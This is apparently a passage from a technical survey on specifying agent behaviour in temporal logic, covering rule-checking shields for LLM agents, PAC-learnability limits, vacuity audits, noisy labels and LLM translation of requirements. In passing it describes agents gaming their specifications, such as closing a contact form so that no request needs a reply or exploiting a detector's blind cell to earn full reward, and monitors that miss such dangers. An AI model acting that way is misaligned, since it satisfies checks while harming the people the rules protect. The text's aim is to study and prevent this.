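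| Model | Runs that follow the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% compliance follows from the design, because no call that breaks a rule runs. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, since an agent that did nothing would also break no rules. Generating a permitted alternative seems to avoid much of the harm that forced stops caused in *AgentLTL*.

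Training does not guarantee compliance. After training, Qwen3-4B still averaged only 0.80 compliance on unfamiliar patterns. Training also requires many attempts where violations do no harm, while a checker works from the first call. When the manual changes, an engineer can replace the checker's rules, but a trained agent may need retraining.

But a checker has to stay in place and needs reliable labels for every tool call. It also covers only what passes through the tools, so MENTOR can't correct what an agent writes to a customer, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. A trained agent can learn to take a rule into account from the start of its plan, while a checker that judges one call at a time intervenes only when the agent is about to break the rule. MENTOR looks further ahead, but only as far as its list of outcomes allows.

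No experiment here compares training and checking on the same model. Elkoussy and Perez used one rule language for both, but they trained one model and checked seven others, and didn't report how the trained model performs under a checker. In Neufeld's *Pac-Man* tests, the agent that was both trained and checked won the most games.

Elkoussy and Perez point out that a refusal can itself do harm, because stopping an agent partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose a travel agent cancels a customer's old flight and then finds that every permitted replacement is sold out. If the shield refuses "done" at that point, the customer still doesn't get the old seat back. The shield would have had to refuse the cancellation, which would have required information that the replacements might sell out.

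## What cannot be guaranteed without a model

A robot facing two unmarked doors needs a mentor only because it can't come back from the wrong one. If it could restart, it would try both doors and remember which was right. But restarts don't help if the event that distinguishes a good policy from a bad one is too rare to observe.

Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a permitted probability of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for discounted reward.

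*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if it is "finitary", meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, "stay out of *d* for 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬*d*, F *a* and G F *a* are not.

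### Two buttons

Suppose the robot stands at *g* in front of a green button and a red one, and presses one of them at every step. A press usually does nothing. In warehouse A, each press of green moves the robot to room *h* with probability *p*, and each press of red moves it to room *q* with probability *p*. In warehouse B, the colours are swapped. The robot can leave either room only by a restart during training. The task is F *h*.

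A robot that always presses green succeeds with probability 1 in warehouse A and 0 in warehouse B. For any policy, the two satisfaction probabilities add to 1, because the press that finally moves the robot to *h* in one warehouse would have moved it to *q* in the other. So if the tolerance is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both warehouses.

Let *p* be one in a million. The chance that 100,000 presses reveal anything is

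$$1-(1-0.000001)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095.$$

In the other 90% of cases, the robot's data look the same in both warehouses and it has to guess. Overall, it picks the right button about 55% of the time. Yang and colleagues proved that any learner needs at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples if *p* is one in a thousand, 1.6 million if it is one in a million and 1.6 billion if it is one in a billion. Since *p* can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every warehouse.

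The safety requirement G ¬*q* fails in the same way. The robot ends up in one of the rooms with probability 1, so it avoids *q* forever if and only if it reaches *h*.

The proof extends this to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a pattern of labels that satisfies it if repeated forever, but after any number of repetitions some continuation can still violate it, or else it has a pattern for which satisfaction and violation are swapped. For the delivery robot, the pattern is a round of deliveries, and the continuation is a step into *d*. Yang and colleagues build the two warehouses around this pattern. The robot makes deliveries at *g*, keeps making them after it reaches *h*, and enters *d* after it reaches *q*, so satisfying the formula amounts to reaching *h*.

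This limit doesn't apply to finitary formulas, because rare events hardly affect them. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per step has at most a 0.0001 chance of happening within 100 steps, so a learner that has never observed it loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

### When small errors change the best policy

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* contains a parallel result, found at about the same time. Its learner runs forever and outputs a policy after every step, and the guarantee limits the total number of these policies that may be worse than the tolerance allows.

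Two environments have the same two actions. In one, the first action is always safe and the second breaks the rule with a probability of one in a million per step. In the other, the second action is safe and the first carries that risk. A guarantee that a learner will, with 90% confidence, output at most 50,000 bad policies can't hold in both environments. Every policy is bad in at least one of them, so of any 100,001 policies, at least 50,001 are bad in the same one. But the learner has about a 90% chance of observing no violation in its first 100,001 steps, and until it observes one, it can't determine which environment it is in.

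This proof uses one example to rule out a guarantee for the class of safety specifications, and a variant does the same for reaching a goal. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it applies to each formula separately.

The framework paper also shows that a tiny change in probabilities can change the best policy. Suppose a robot on a ledge must never fall. It can hold still or jump to a platform where it would be safe forever. On a dry ledge, holding still always works and jumping always fails. On a slightly damp ledge, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step it holds still, and a jump has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Holding still there eventually leads to a fall, so the best policy is to jump at once. That policy always fails on the dry ledge, where holding still would keep the robot safe forever.

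The ledges' transition probabilities differ by at most one in a million. An error that small would have little effect on discounted reward. The paper uses this contrast with the specification to prove that no step-by-step translation into discounted reward can guarantee that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the specification.

Neither result prevents a learner from converging eventually. The framework paper left open whether any algorithm converges for all of LTL. The later method that solves a series of discounted problems does, but it cannot detect when it has converged.

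### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues tested whether the number of samples existing algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. They combined five reward schemes, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and colleagues, with three learning rules to get 15 algorithms. They ran these on the button problem with values of *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 10 to 100,000 samples. For each combination, they measured how often the algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the best.

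With Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme and Q-learning, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 for every value of *p* as the number of samples grew, but the rise came after more samples when *p* was smaller. The other algorithms behaved similarly. All the algorithms also showed a similar pattern in a grid world where the robot often got stuck in place and some cells were traps.

The algorithms learn given enough samples, but an engineer who doesn't know *p* can't tell whether 100,000 samples were enough.

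### Building a model from samples is not enough

Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers learners that build a model, even if they have a simulator that can start from any state and sample any action, so these failures are not specific to model-free learning.

In the button problem, a learner that counts outcomes will probably have recorded no effect from either button after 100,000 presses. Its model then predicts that the robot stays at *g* forever, so all policies look equally good and planning with the model is no better than guessing.

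Knowledge that the samples don't contain can help. If the learner has a list of the possible transitions, even without their probabilities, it needs no samples to solve the button problem, because the list shows which button can lead to *h*. A 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu has a PAC guarantee for LTL if the learner has such a list. A mentor who knows which button to press would help just as much.

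### Knowing how long to wait

A single number can also be enough for the learner. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines this number as the "ε-recurrence time" T. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps returning to every state in that set. T is the number of steps within which the run visits every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an environment with a choice of actions, T is the largest such number over all policies that fix one action per state.

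In the button example, with *p* at one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million. A robot that knows this can tell that 100,000 steps without an event are too few to rule one out.

Knowing T is enough to evaluate a given policy without a model. The engineer runs the policy 600 times for T steps each, restarting each time, and computes the fraction of runs whose final pattern satisfies the acceptance condition. With ε = 0.05, this fraction is within 0.1 of the true satisfaction probability with 90% confidence.

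To find a good policy, Perez and colleagues do use a model. Their algorithm, ω-PAC, resembles R-MAX and works as follows:

1. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than *k* times in a state leads straight to success.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it for T steps from the start.
3. It updates the model, and stops once it has tried every action *k* times in all the states that the policy can reach within T steps.

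The returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples grows polynomially with T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions.

A polynomial number of tries can still be very large. One test used a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for *k* gives about 71 million tries of each action in each state. That many tries guarantees a policy within 0.3 of the best, with 90% confidence. The run took about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy. In another test, far fewer tries were usually enough, so they suspect that the required *k* is larger than necessary.

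If nobody knows T, a lower limit *p*_min on the probability of every possible transition gives a bound:

$$T\ \le\ 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)},$$

where |S| is the number of states. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the run has to pass through all the states along a single path and every step is as unlikely as possible. In the grid, the smallest probability is 0.2, and the bound comes to about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

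The robot can also use a known *p*_min more directly. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, and the robot has taken a step 1,000 times without slipping, it can be almost certain that the step never slips. But *p*_min has to hold for even the rarest event in the building. An engineer may know it for a board game or a piece of software, but can't determine it for a real floor by sampling, for the same reason that the robot can't.

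### Asking for less

The engineer can change the objective instead of supplying knowledge. The simplest change is to limit how long the objective applies. A deadline alone isn't enough, because "at least one delivery in every 100 steps" still applies forever. Adding "for the first 10,000 steps" makes the objective finitary.

Setting a finite horizon makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee can require many samples. In the algorithm that Yang and colleagues rely on, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 8 to 16. Confirming that a risk is low also takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a robot will take ten million steps in its lifetime, each with the same risk of a fatal slip, and the total risk must stay below 1%. The risk per step must then be below about one in a billion. To be 95% confident of that from trials alone, the engineer would need about 3 billion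 steps without a slip, which is 300 times the robot's lifetime total.

**Discounted temporal logic.** *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the infinite run but gives later events less weight. Every temporal operator gets a discount factor λ below 1, and each run gets a score between 0 and 1. If *a* first becomes true after *n* steps, F *a* scores λⁿ. If *d* first becomes true after *n* steps, G ¬*d* scores 1 − λⁿ. The score of a conjunction is the lower of its two formulas' scores.

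A PAC algorithm provably exists for this logic. With λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm in the proof can ignore everything after the first 459 steps, because later steps change the score by less than the tolerance. It plans over those 459 steps and stores every label so far. Even with only two possible labels per step, there are up to 2⁴⁵⁹ histories, so the proof doesn't give a practical method.

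Discounting also changes what the formulas mean. With λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter *d* after 1,000 steps scores 0.99996 on G ¬*d*, almost as much as one that never enters it. No run satisfies both G *a* and F ¬*a*, but the discounted conjunction scores about 0.5 if the robot stays at *a* for 69 steps and then leaves. The robot has to count those steps, and the count grows as λ approaches 1. A finite reward machine is enough when all operators share one discount factor, and Alur and colleagues give a construction, but the best policy may need unlimited memory when the factors differ.

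**Continuous objectives.** Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a PAC guarantee exists for every uniformly continuous objective, although the number of samples need not be polynomial. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the amount of computation is bounded too. Uniform continuity is sufficient for a PAC guarantee but not necessary.

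Under ordinary satisfaction, a run scores either 0 or 1, so two runs whose scores differ by less than 1 have the same score. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when it is finitary.

Yang and colleagues applied the result to three objectives whose learnability was unknown: reward machines with discounting, a version of LTL whose operators expire after a random time, and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. The guarantee for that scheme concerns its score, which matches the satisfaction probability only in the limit. The button problem shows how much this matters. With *p* at one in a million, the policies have these values:

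| Objective | Always the right button | Always the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| F *h* | 1 | 0 |
| G ¬*q* | 1 | 0 |
| Reach *h* within 100 steps | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Avoid *q* for 100 steps | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Discounted F *h*, λ = 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Discounted G ¬*q*, λ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues' score for F *h*, factors 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.09 | 0 |

Except in the first two rows, a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 may press either button and still meet its guarantee. These objectives are learnable because they make the difference between the buttons too small to matter. Ignoring that difference is reasonable for a robot that will be scrapped after 100 steps, but not for one that will press buttons for years.

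A learner can also keep the original formula and report how far its policy might be from the best. Yang and colleagues call this a best-effort guarantee. The guarantee is valid, but the reported gap can be 1, the largest possible value, which gives no information about how good the policy is.

### What a general agent must have learned

The impossibility results concern what a learner can guarantee in advance. Richens and colleagues instead assume that an agent has become competent at many tasks, by whatever means, and ask what knowledge it must contain.

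Each of their subgoals requires the environment and the agent's action to be in a desired set now, at the next step or eventually. As before, *n* is the largest number of subgoals in a row, and δ is the largest fraction by which the agent may fall short of the best possible probability of success.

Suppose the observer wants to know how often a step east succeeds. It can ask the agent to try the step 50 times and choose between two goals, either at most 25 successes or more than 25. The agent's first move shows its choice. If the true probability is 0.8, a competent agent chooses "more than 25". The observer then raises the threshold until the agent switches, which should happen near 40 successes, giving an estimate of 40/50, or 0.8.

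The bound on the error is largest when the true probability is 0.5, where it is about 0.105 for a depth of *n* = 51 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but the bound is the same if its goals have a depth of 451.

The researchers tested this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, the same rate as the theorem's bound.

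The theorem does not guarantee that a general agent knows about rare transitions, the events that make a PAC learner fail. For a transition with a probability of one in a million, the bound at *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0002, some 200 times the probability. An agent could therefore believe that the transition never happens and still meet the condition. The goals would need more than 2 million steps to bring the bound down to the size of the probability.

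**Agents the theorem doesn't cover.** The delivery robot follows one policy for one formula. It may step east from some cell whether the step succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, so an observer can't infer the success rate from its behaviour. However, Richens and colleagues point out that competence at a small set of *n* composite goals is enough for the proof.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes can also do without a model, but for a different reason. If such an agent wants to be at *a* immediately, it prefers east to north when east is likelier to get it there. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.2 and 0.1, so the choice doesn't reveal the probabilities. Answers to questions about 50 tries do reveal them, because those answers depend on how large the probability is.

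**Traps.** The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which matters because the agent has to return to the same cell for each new try. But the agent can step onto the ramp to the basement only once, so the theorem doesn't cover the transitions that matter most for "never enter a trap". It doesn't cover the button problem either, because the robot can't leave *h* or *q*.

### The case for explicit models, and the reply

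Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Model-free learning is attractive partly because it avoids the difficult job of modelling the world. If a general agent has to learn a model anyway, designers may as well build one explicitly. An explicit model can reduce the data an agent needs, and people can inspect it.

A model can also support verification. Several safety proposals, including one by Dalrymple and colleagues from 2024, use a predictive model to check an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. Temporal logic suits this well because, given a model and an automaton, software can compute the probability that a policy satisfies the specification. A table of action values alone does not allow this check. Perez and colleagues note that finding the best policy takes time polynomial in the size of the product of the model and the automaton.

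One worry is that model-free agents may become capable in environments that nobody can model. Richens and colleagues answer that one could extract a model from the agent itself, and that more capable agents would yield more accurate models. They present this as a research direction, since their algorithms would still have to scale to realistic systems. The extracted model would also have the gaps just described, at traps and rare events.

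Verification applies to the model, which may differ from the warehouse. If both buttons do nothing in the model, software will certify that the robot avoids *q* with probability 1, even though the wrong button in the real warehouse eventually leads to *q* with probability 1.

But an explicit model at least lets people find the mistake. An engineer can object to the entry "never" and replace it with what the data support. After 100,000 presses of a button without an event, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3 in 100,000. The software can then certify only that a robot pressing this button avoids *q* for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.97. It cannot give any guarantee for an unlimited number of steps.

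In practice, model-free methods have been effective even in environments with continuous states, as the framework paper acknowledges at its end. It suggests that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible, and that the theory needs better measures of difficulty. Accurate models of real systems are also hard to learn, and a model's errors limit how well a planner can perform. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model.

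The reply is fair, because the impossibility theorems concern the worst possible environment and don't imply that a learned policy is bad. Many warehouses have no one-in-a-million trapdoor. But success in experiments can't show that a particular warehouse has none, because a test of 100,000 steps would miss one about 90% of the time, whether or not the policy came from a model.

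## What a satisfied specification shows

Suppose a shop wants every customer request answered, and an engineer writes G (*request* → F *reply*). An agent can satisfy this formula by answering every request, or by closing the contact form so that no request arrives. Both policies have satisfaction probability 1. The second satisfies the formula vacuously, because the formula requires a reply only if there is a request.

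Vacuous satisfaction is sometimes desirable. A robot that never spills oil vacuously satisfies "clean up every spill", which is better than spilling oil and cleaning it up. The formula is satisfied whether or not the vacuity is desirable, so an engineer who wants the form to stay open has to add that as a requirement.

### Whether a clause mattered

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proposes an audit that checks whether a policy used a given clause. The main example is FrozenLake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula is

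$$\mathrm{F}\,\textit{goal}\;\land\;\mathrm{G}\,\neg\textit{hole}\;\land\;\mathrm{G}\,(\textit{act}\to\mathrm{F}\,\textit{reset}),$$

so an agent that steps on the activation square must visit the reset square at that step or later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses both squares and the other crosses neither.

The audit checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if a reset were impossible. Replacing *reset* with "false" turns the last clause into G ¬*act*. The route that avoids both squares satisfies this stricter formula, but the other route violates it, so only the other route needed the reset. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that didn't need the reset.

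A high score may be the environment's doing, so the audit also computes the lowest score that any comparably successful policy could have. On this lake it is zero. Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards, and the reported averages imply the following counts:

| Reward | Successful policies that never needed the reset |
|---|---|
| Only for satisfying the formula | 44 of 50 |
| The same, with shaping for progress | 24 of 50 |
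| For the ordinary task, ignoring the formula | 28 of 49 |

The first group's average score was 0.237 higher than that of comparable policies. All the policies in the table satisfied the formula and earned the same task reward, so checking only those two results would not have shown the difference. Observing a policy that always avoids the activation square also gives no evidence of what it would do if it ended up there. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force it into that situation.

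In a version of the game *Taxi*, every trained policy avoided the situation that requires a maintenance visit, regardless of the reward used to train it. Their behavior therefore doesn't show that training taught the agent to make such visits.

### Whether a clause influenced training

Bacchiani proved that removing a clause from the formula, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can be misleading. A policy that satisfies the full formula with probability 1 also satisfies the formula without the clause with probability 1, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. If such a policy exists, any difference between the trained agents may only reflect which of several equally good policies each one happened to find.

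A valid comparison needs two objectives that no single policy can satisfy. Bacchiani trained one group of policies to visit the activation square and another to avoid it. The two groups' movements differed by 0.618 on a statistical measure of distance, above the 0.026 threshold for chance differences. A clause about this square therefore affects training, but the experiment doesn't show how much the original reset clause influenced the earlier policies.

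Invalid comparisons are easy to set up by accident. Bacchiani found 4,526 places in 173 published specifications where one could weaken a formula. Only 631 remained after screening out simpler problems, such as two different edits with the same effect.

### When the labels are wrong

The audit assumes the labels are correct. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses the danger zone 1% of the time. If the robot enters *d* for one step, there is a 1% chance that the automaton records a clean run instead of moving to q₂. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs enter *d* once, about ten of them look clean. Ignoring false alarms, the measured satisfaction probability is then 90.1% instead of 90%, which hardly matters.

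But the same 1% could come from one cell in a hundred that the detector always misses, perhaps because a shelf blocks the camera. If the shortest route to *a* crosses that cell, the robot earns full reward for taking that route on every lap. The measured satisfaction probability is then 1, although the true probability is 0. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever earns reward. A shield that relies on the same detector won't block the move into that cell either.

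False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the detector wrongly reports *d* on 1% of ordinary steps, the chance of no false alarm in 1,000 such steps is about 0.00004, so the automaton almost always ends in q₂.

*Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) is an early attempt to handle uncertain labels. It uses a "restraining bolt", a monitor with its own sensors that rewards an agent for following a formula. The monitor treats a fact as true if its classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.5, but the agent receives a small penalty if the probability is no higher than 0.9. In one grid task, the agent could satisfy the formula by visiting either of two corners. The classifier for one corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent learned to visit the other.

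This encourages the agent to meet its obligations where the monitor can confirm them. It doesn't help with missed dangers, because a danger zone with a probability of 0.4 counts as absent and carries no penalty. The agents followed all four formulas in the grid world, but the method failed on the game *Breakout*.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, keep a probability for each state of a reward machine instead of a single current state. The probabilities take into account how rare a fact is. In their example, 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not one is there. A detection is correct only 65% of the time, because the other 106 cells produce false detections.

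By the same reasoning, the detector's silence doesn't prove that the robot avoided *d*. Suppose the robot wanders at random, one cell in a hundred is dangerous and the detector is right 99% of the time. If the detector is silent at a given step, the chance that the robot is in *d* is about 0.01%. Over 1,000 silent steps, the chance that it has been there at least once is about 10%.

Parac and colleagues' agent also learns the reward machine from noisy runs. It usually did about as well as an agent given the correct machine, while an older method that treated every label as correct did much worse under noise. When detections were right 80% of the time, the agent did well on sequences of up to three places, but its performance dropped drastically at five. At that accuracy, five detections in a row are all correct only about a third of the time.

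The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run ends and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person checks. This excludes the case of the blocked camera, where nobody notices the failure.

### When the formula is wrong

Engineers usually notice when a formula is too strict, because the agent fails or gets stuck. A formula that is too weak is easier to satisfy than the engineer intended, so it can produce excellent results. If someone writes ¬*d* instead of G ¬*d*, the formula covers only the first step, so a robot that enters the danger zone on its second step still satisfies it.

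In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. Students got 47% of the formulas wrong over two rounds, and researchers who already knew LTL got 28% wrong. The most common error was leaving out "always".

People did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of 15% to 24%. But half of the students in one round, and nine of eleven in another, read *p* U *q* as "weak until", which doesn't require *q* to happen.

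MENTOR and similar systems use language models to translate manuals, but these models also make many mistakes. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of GPT-4o's formulas required an output as soon as the system entered a mode, although the original requirement didn't.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer models on sentences derived from randomly generated formulas. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Random formulas can be stranger than those an engineer would write, but the models got only 76% and 74% right on an older benchmark of 43 formulas. Faulty English caused some of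 the failures. The researchers inspected the paraphrases that every model had failed on, and rewriting the faulty ones raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

The kind of error matters as well as the rate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in its failed translations, some of which had more than one. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system violated the requirement. An agent trained on one of those 23 formulas could violate the requirement and still get a perfect score.

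Asking the user to resolve ambiguities during translation helps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites accuracy of 86% when a person can do this and 44% when no one can. Bayat and colleagues' system turns each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. But the rules translate *p* U *q* as "*p* holds until *q* holds", which leaves unclear whether *q* has to happen. A user could confirm that sentence while making the same mistake as Greenman and colleagues' students.

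### Learning the formula from examples

A person who can't write a formula may still recognise unacceptable behaviour. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, therefore show the person one run at a time and ask whether it is acceptable. The software works as follows:

1. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far, and takes one of the smallest as its current guess.
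2. It picks a rival formula and looks for a run that satisfies one of the two but not the other. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it discards the rival.
3. It asks the person about that run and removes every formula that disagrees with the answer. At least one of the two has to go.
4. It repeats this until no remaining formula differs from its guess.

In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one point the software's candidate formula is G (*pickup* → F X *deliver*), which allows one delivery to serve several pickups. The software presents the run "pickup, pickup, deliver" and the person rejects it, which rules out that formula. The software found the right formula after 20 questions, or 16 when the person also gave the hint that a delivery must follow every pickup.

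Across 20 test formulas, the software needed an average of 16.2 questions, the first ten about random runs. The largest formulas took 20.9 questions on average and 32 at most, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the runs had to be possible in a particular environment, the average was 12.5. The software always identified either the right formula or one equivalent to it on all possible runs.

A program played the person in these tests and never made a mistake. With real people, one wrong answer would permanently remove the correct formula. Someone who is right 95% of the time would answer 20 questions without a mistake only 36% of the time. Wrong hints did no harm when the software used them only to decide which rival formulas to examine first, but its success rate fell to between 54% and 74% when it used them to exclude formulas.

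*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with a different kind of error, in which faulty sensors or lost data corrupt the recorded runs. Its method considers several slightly altered versions of each run and looks for a small formula that fits at least one version of every run.

Roy and Huang's formulas apply to finite runs, where G F *a* only means that the robot is at *a* at the end. The software therefore can't learn from answers about finite runs that deliveries must continue forever.

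### Testing a finished policy

An engineer can also run the finished policy many times and check each run against the formula, without knowing how the policy works. For safety, a standard bound applies, which Roy and Huang use to test learned formulas. If N independent runs all pass, the engineer can be 1 − δ confident that the probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

After 300 clean runs of 1,000 steps, the engineer can be 95% confident that the robot enters *d* in at most 1% of such runs. This doesn't cover later steps, a different warehouse or a danger that the detector always misses. An independent check of the labels, such as a person watching some of the runs, can help catch missed dangers.

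Vacuity weakens the evidence further. Suppose the robot must stop whenever a person steps in front of it, and one does so in only 1% of runs. About three of the 300 runs then test the rule. If the robot passes all three, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that situation is 63%.

Roy and Huang met the same problem when they tested wrong formulas on random runs in simulated environments. Sixty tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. The remaining formulas disagreed with the correct ones on at most about 0.2% of random runs, but a trained agent doesn't act at random and might often reach the situations where they disagree.

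No finite run can confirm or refute a liveness property such as G F *a*, which requires *a* to hold infinitely often, so testers usually add a deadline. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) tested a *Mario Kart* policy on 100 runs. One rule required the car to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. The policy followed this rule in 8% of runs at first, and in 99% after the researchers changed the reward and retrained it.

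With one failure in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. The average score had improved greatly, but the worst violation was as severe as before, at −19 on the researchers' graded scale.

Passing such a test shows that the car usually returns in time, but not that it would do so forever. To draw conclusions about infinite runs, the engineer needs to know more, such as the recurrence time in Perez and colleagues' algorithm, which indicates how long a run must be to show its final pattern.
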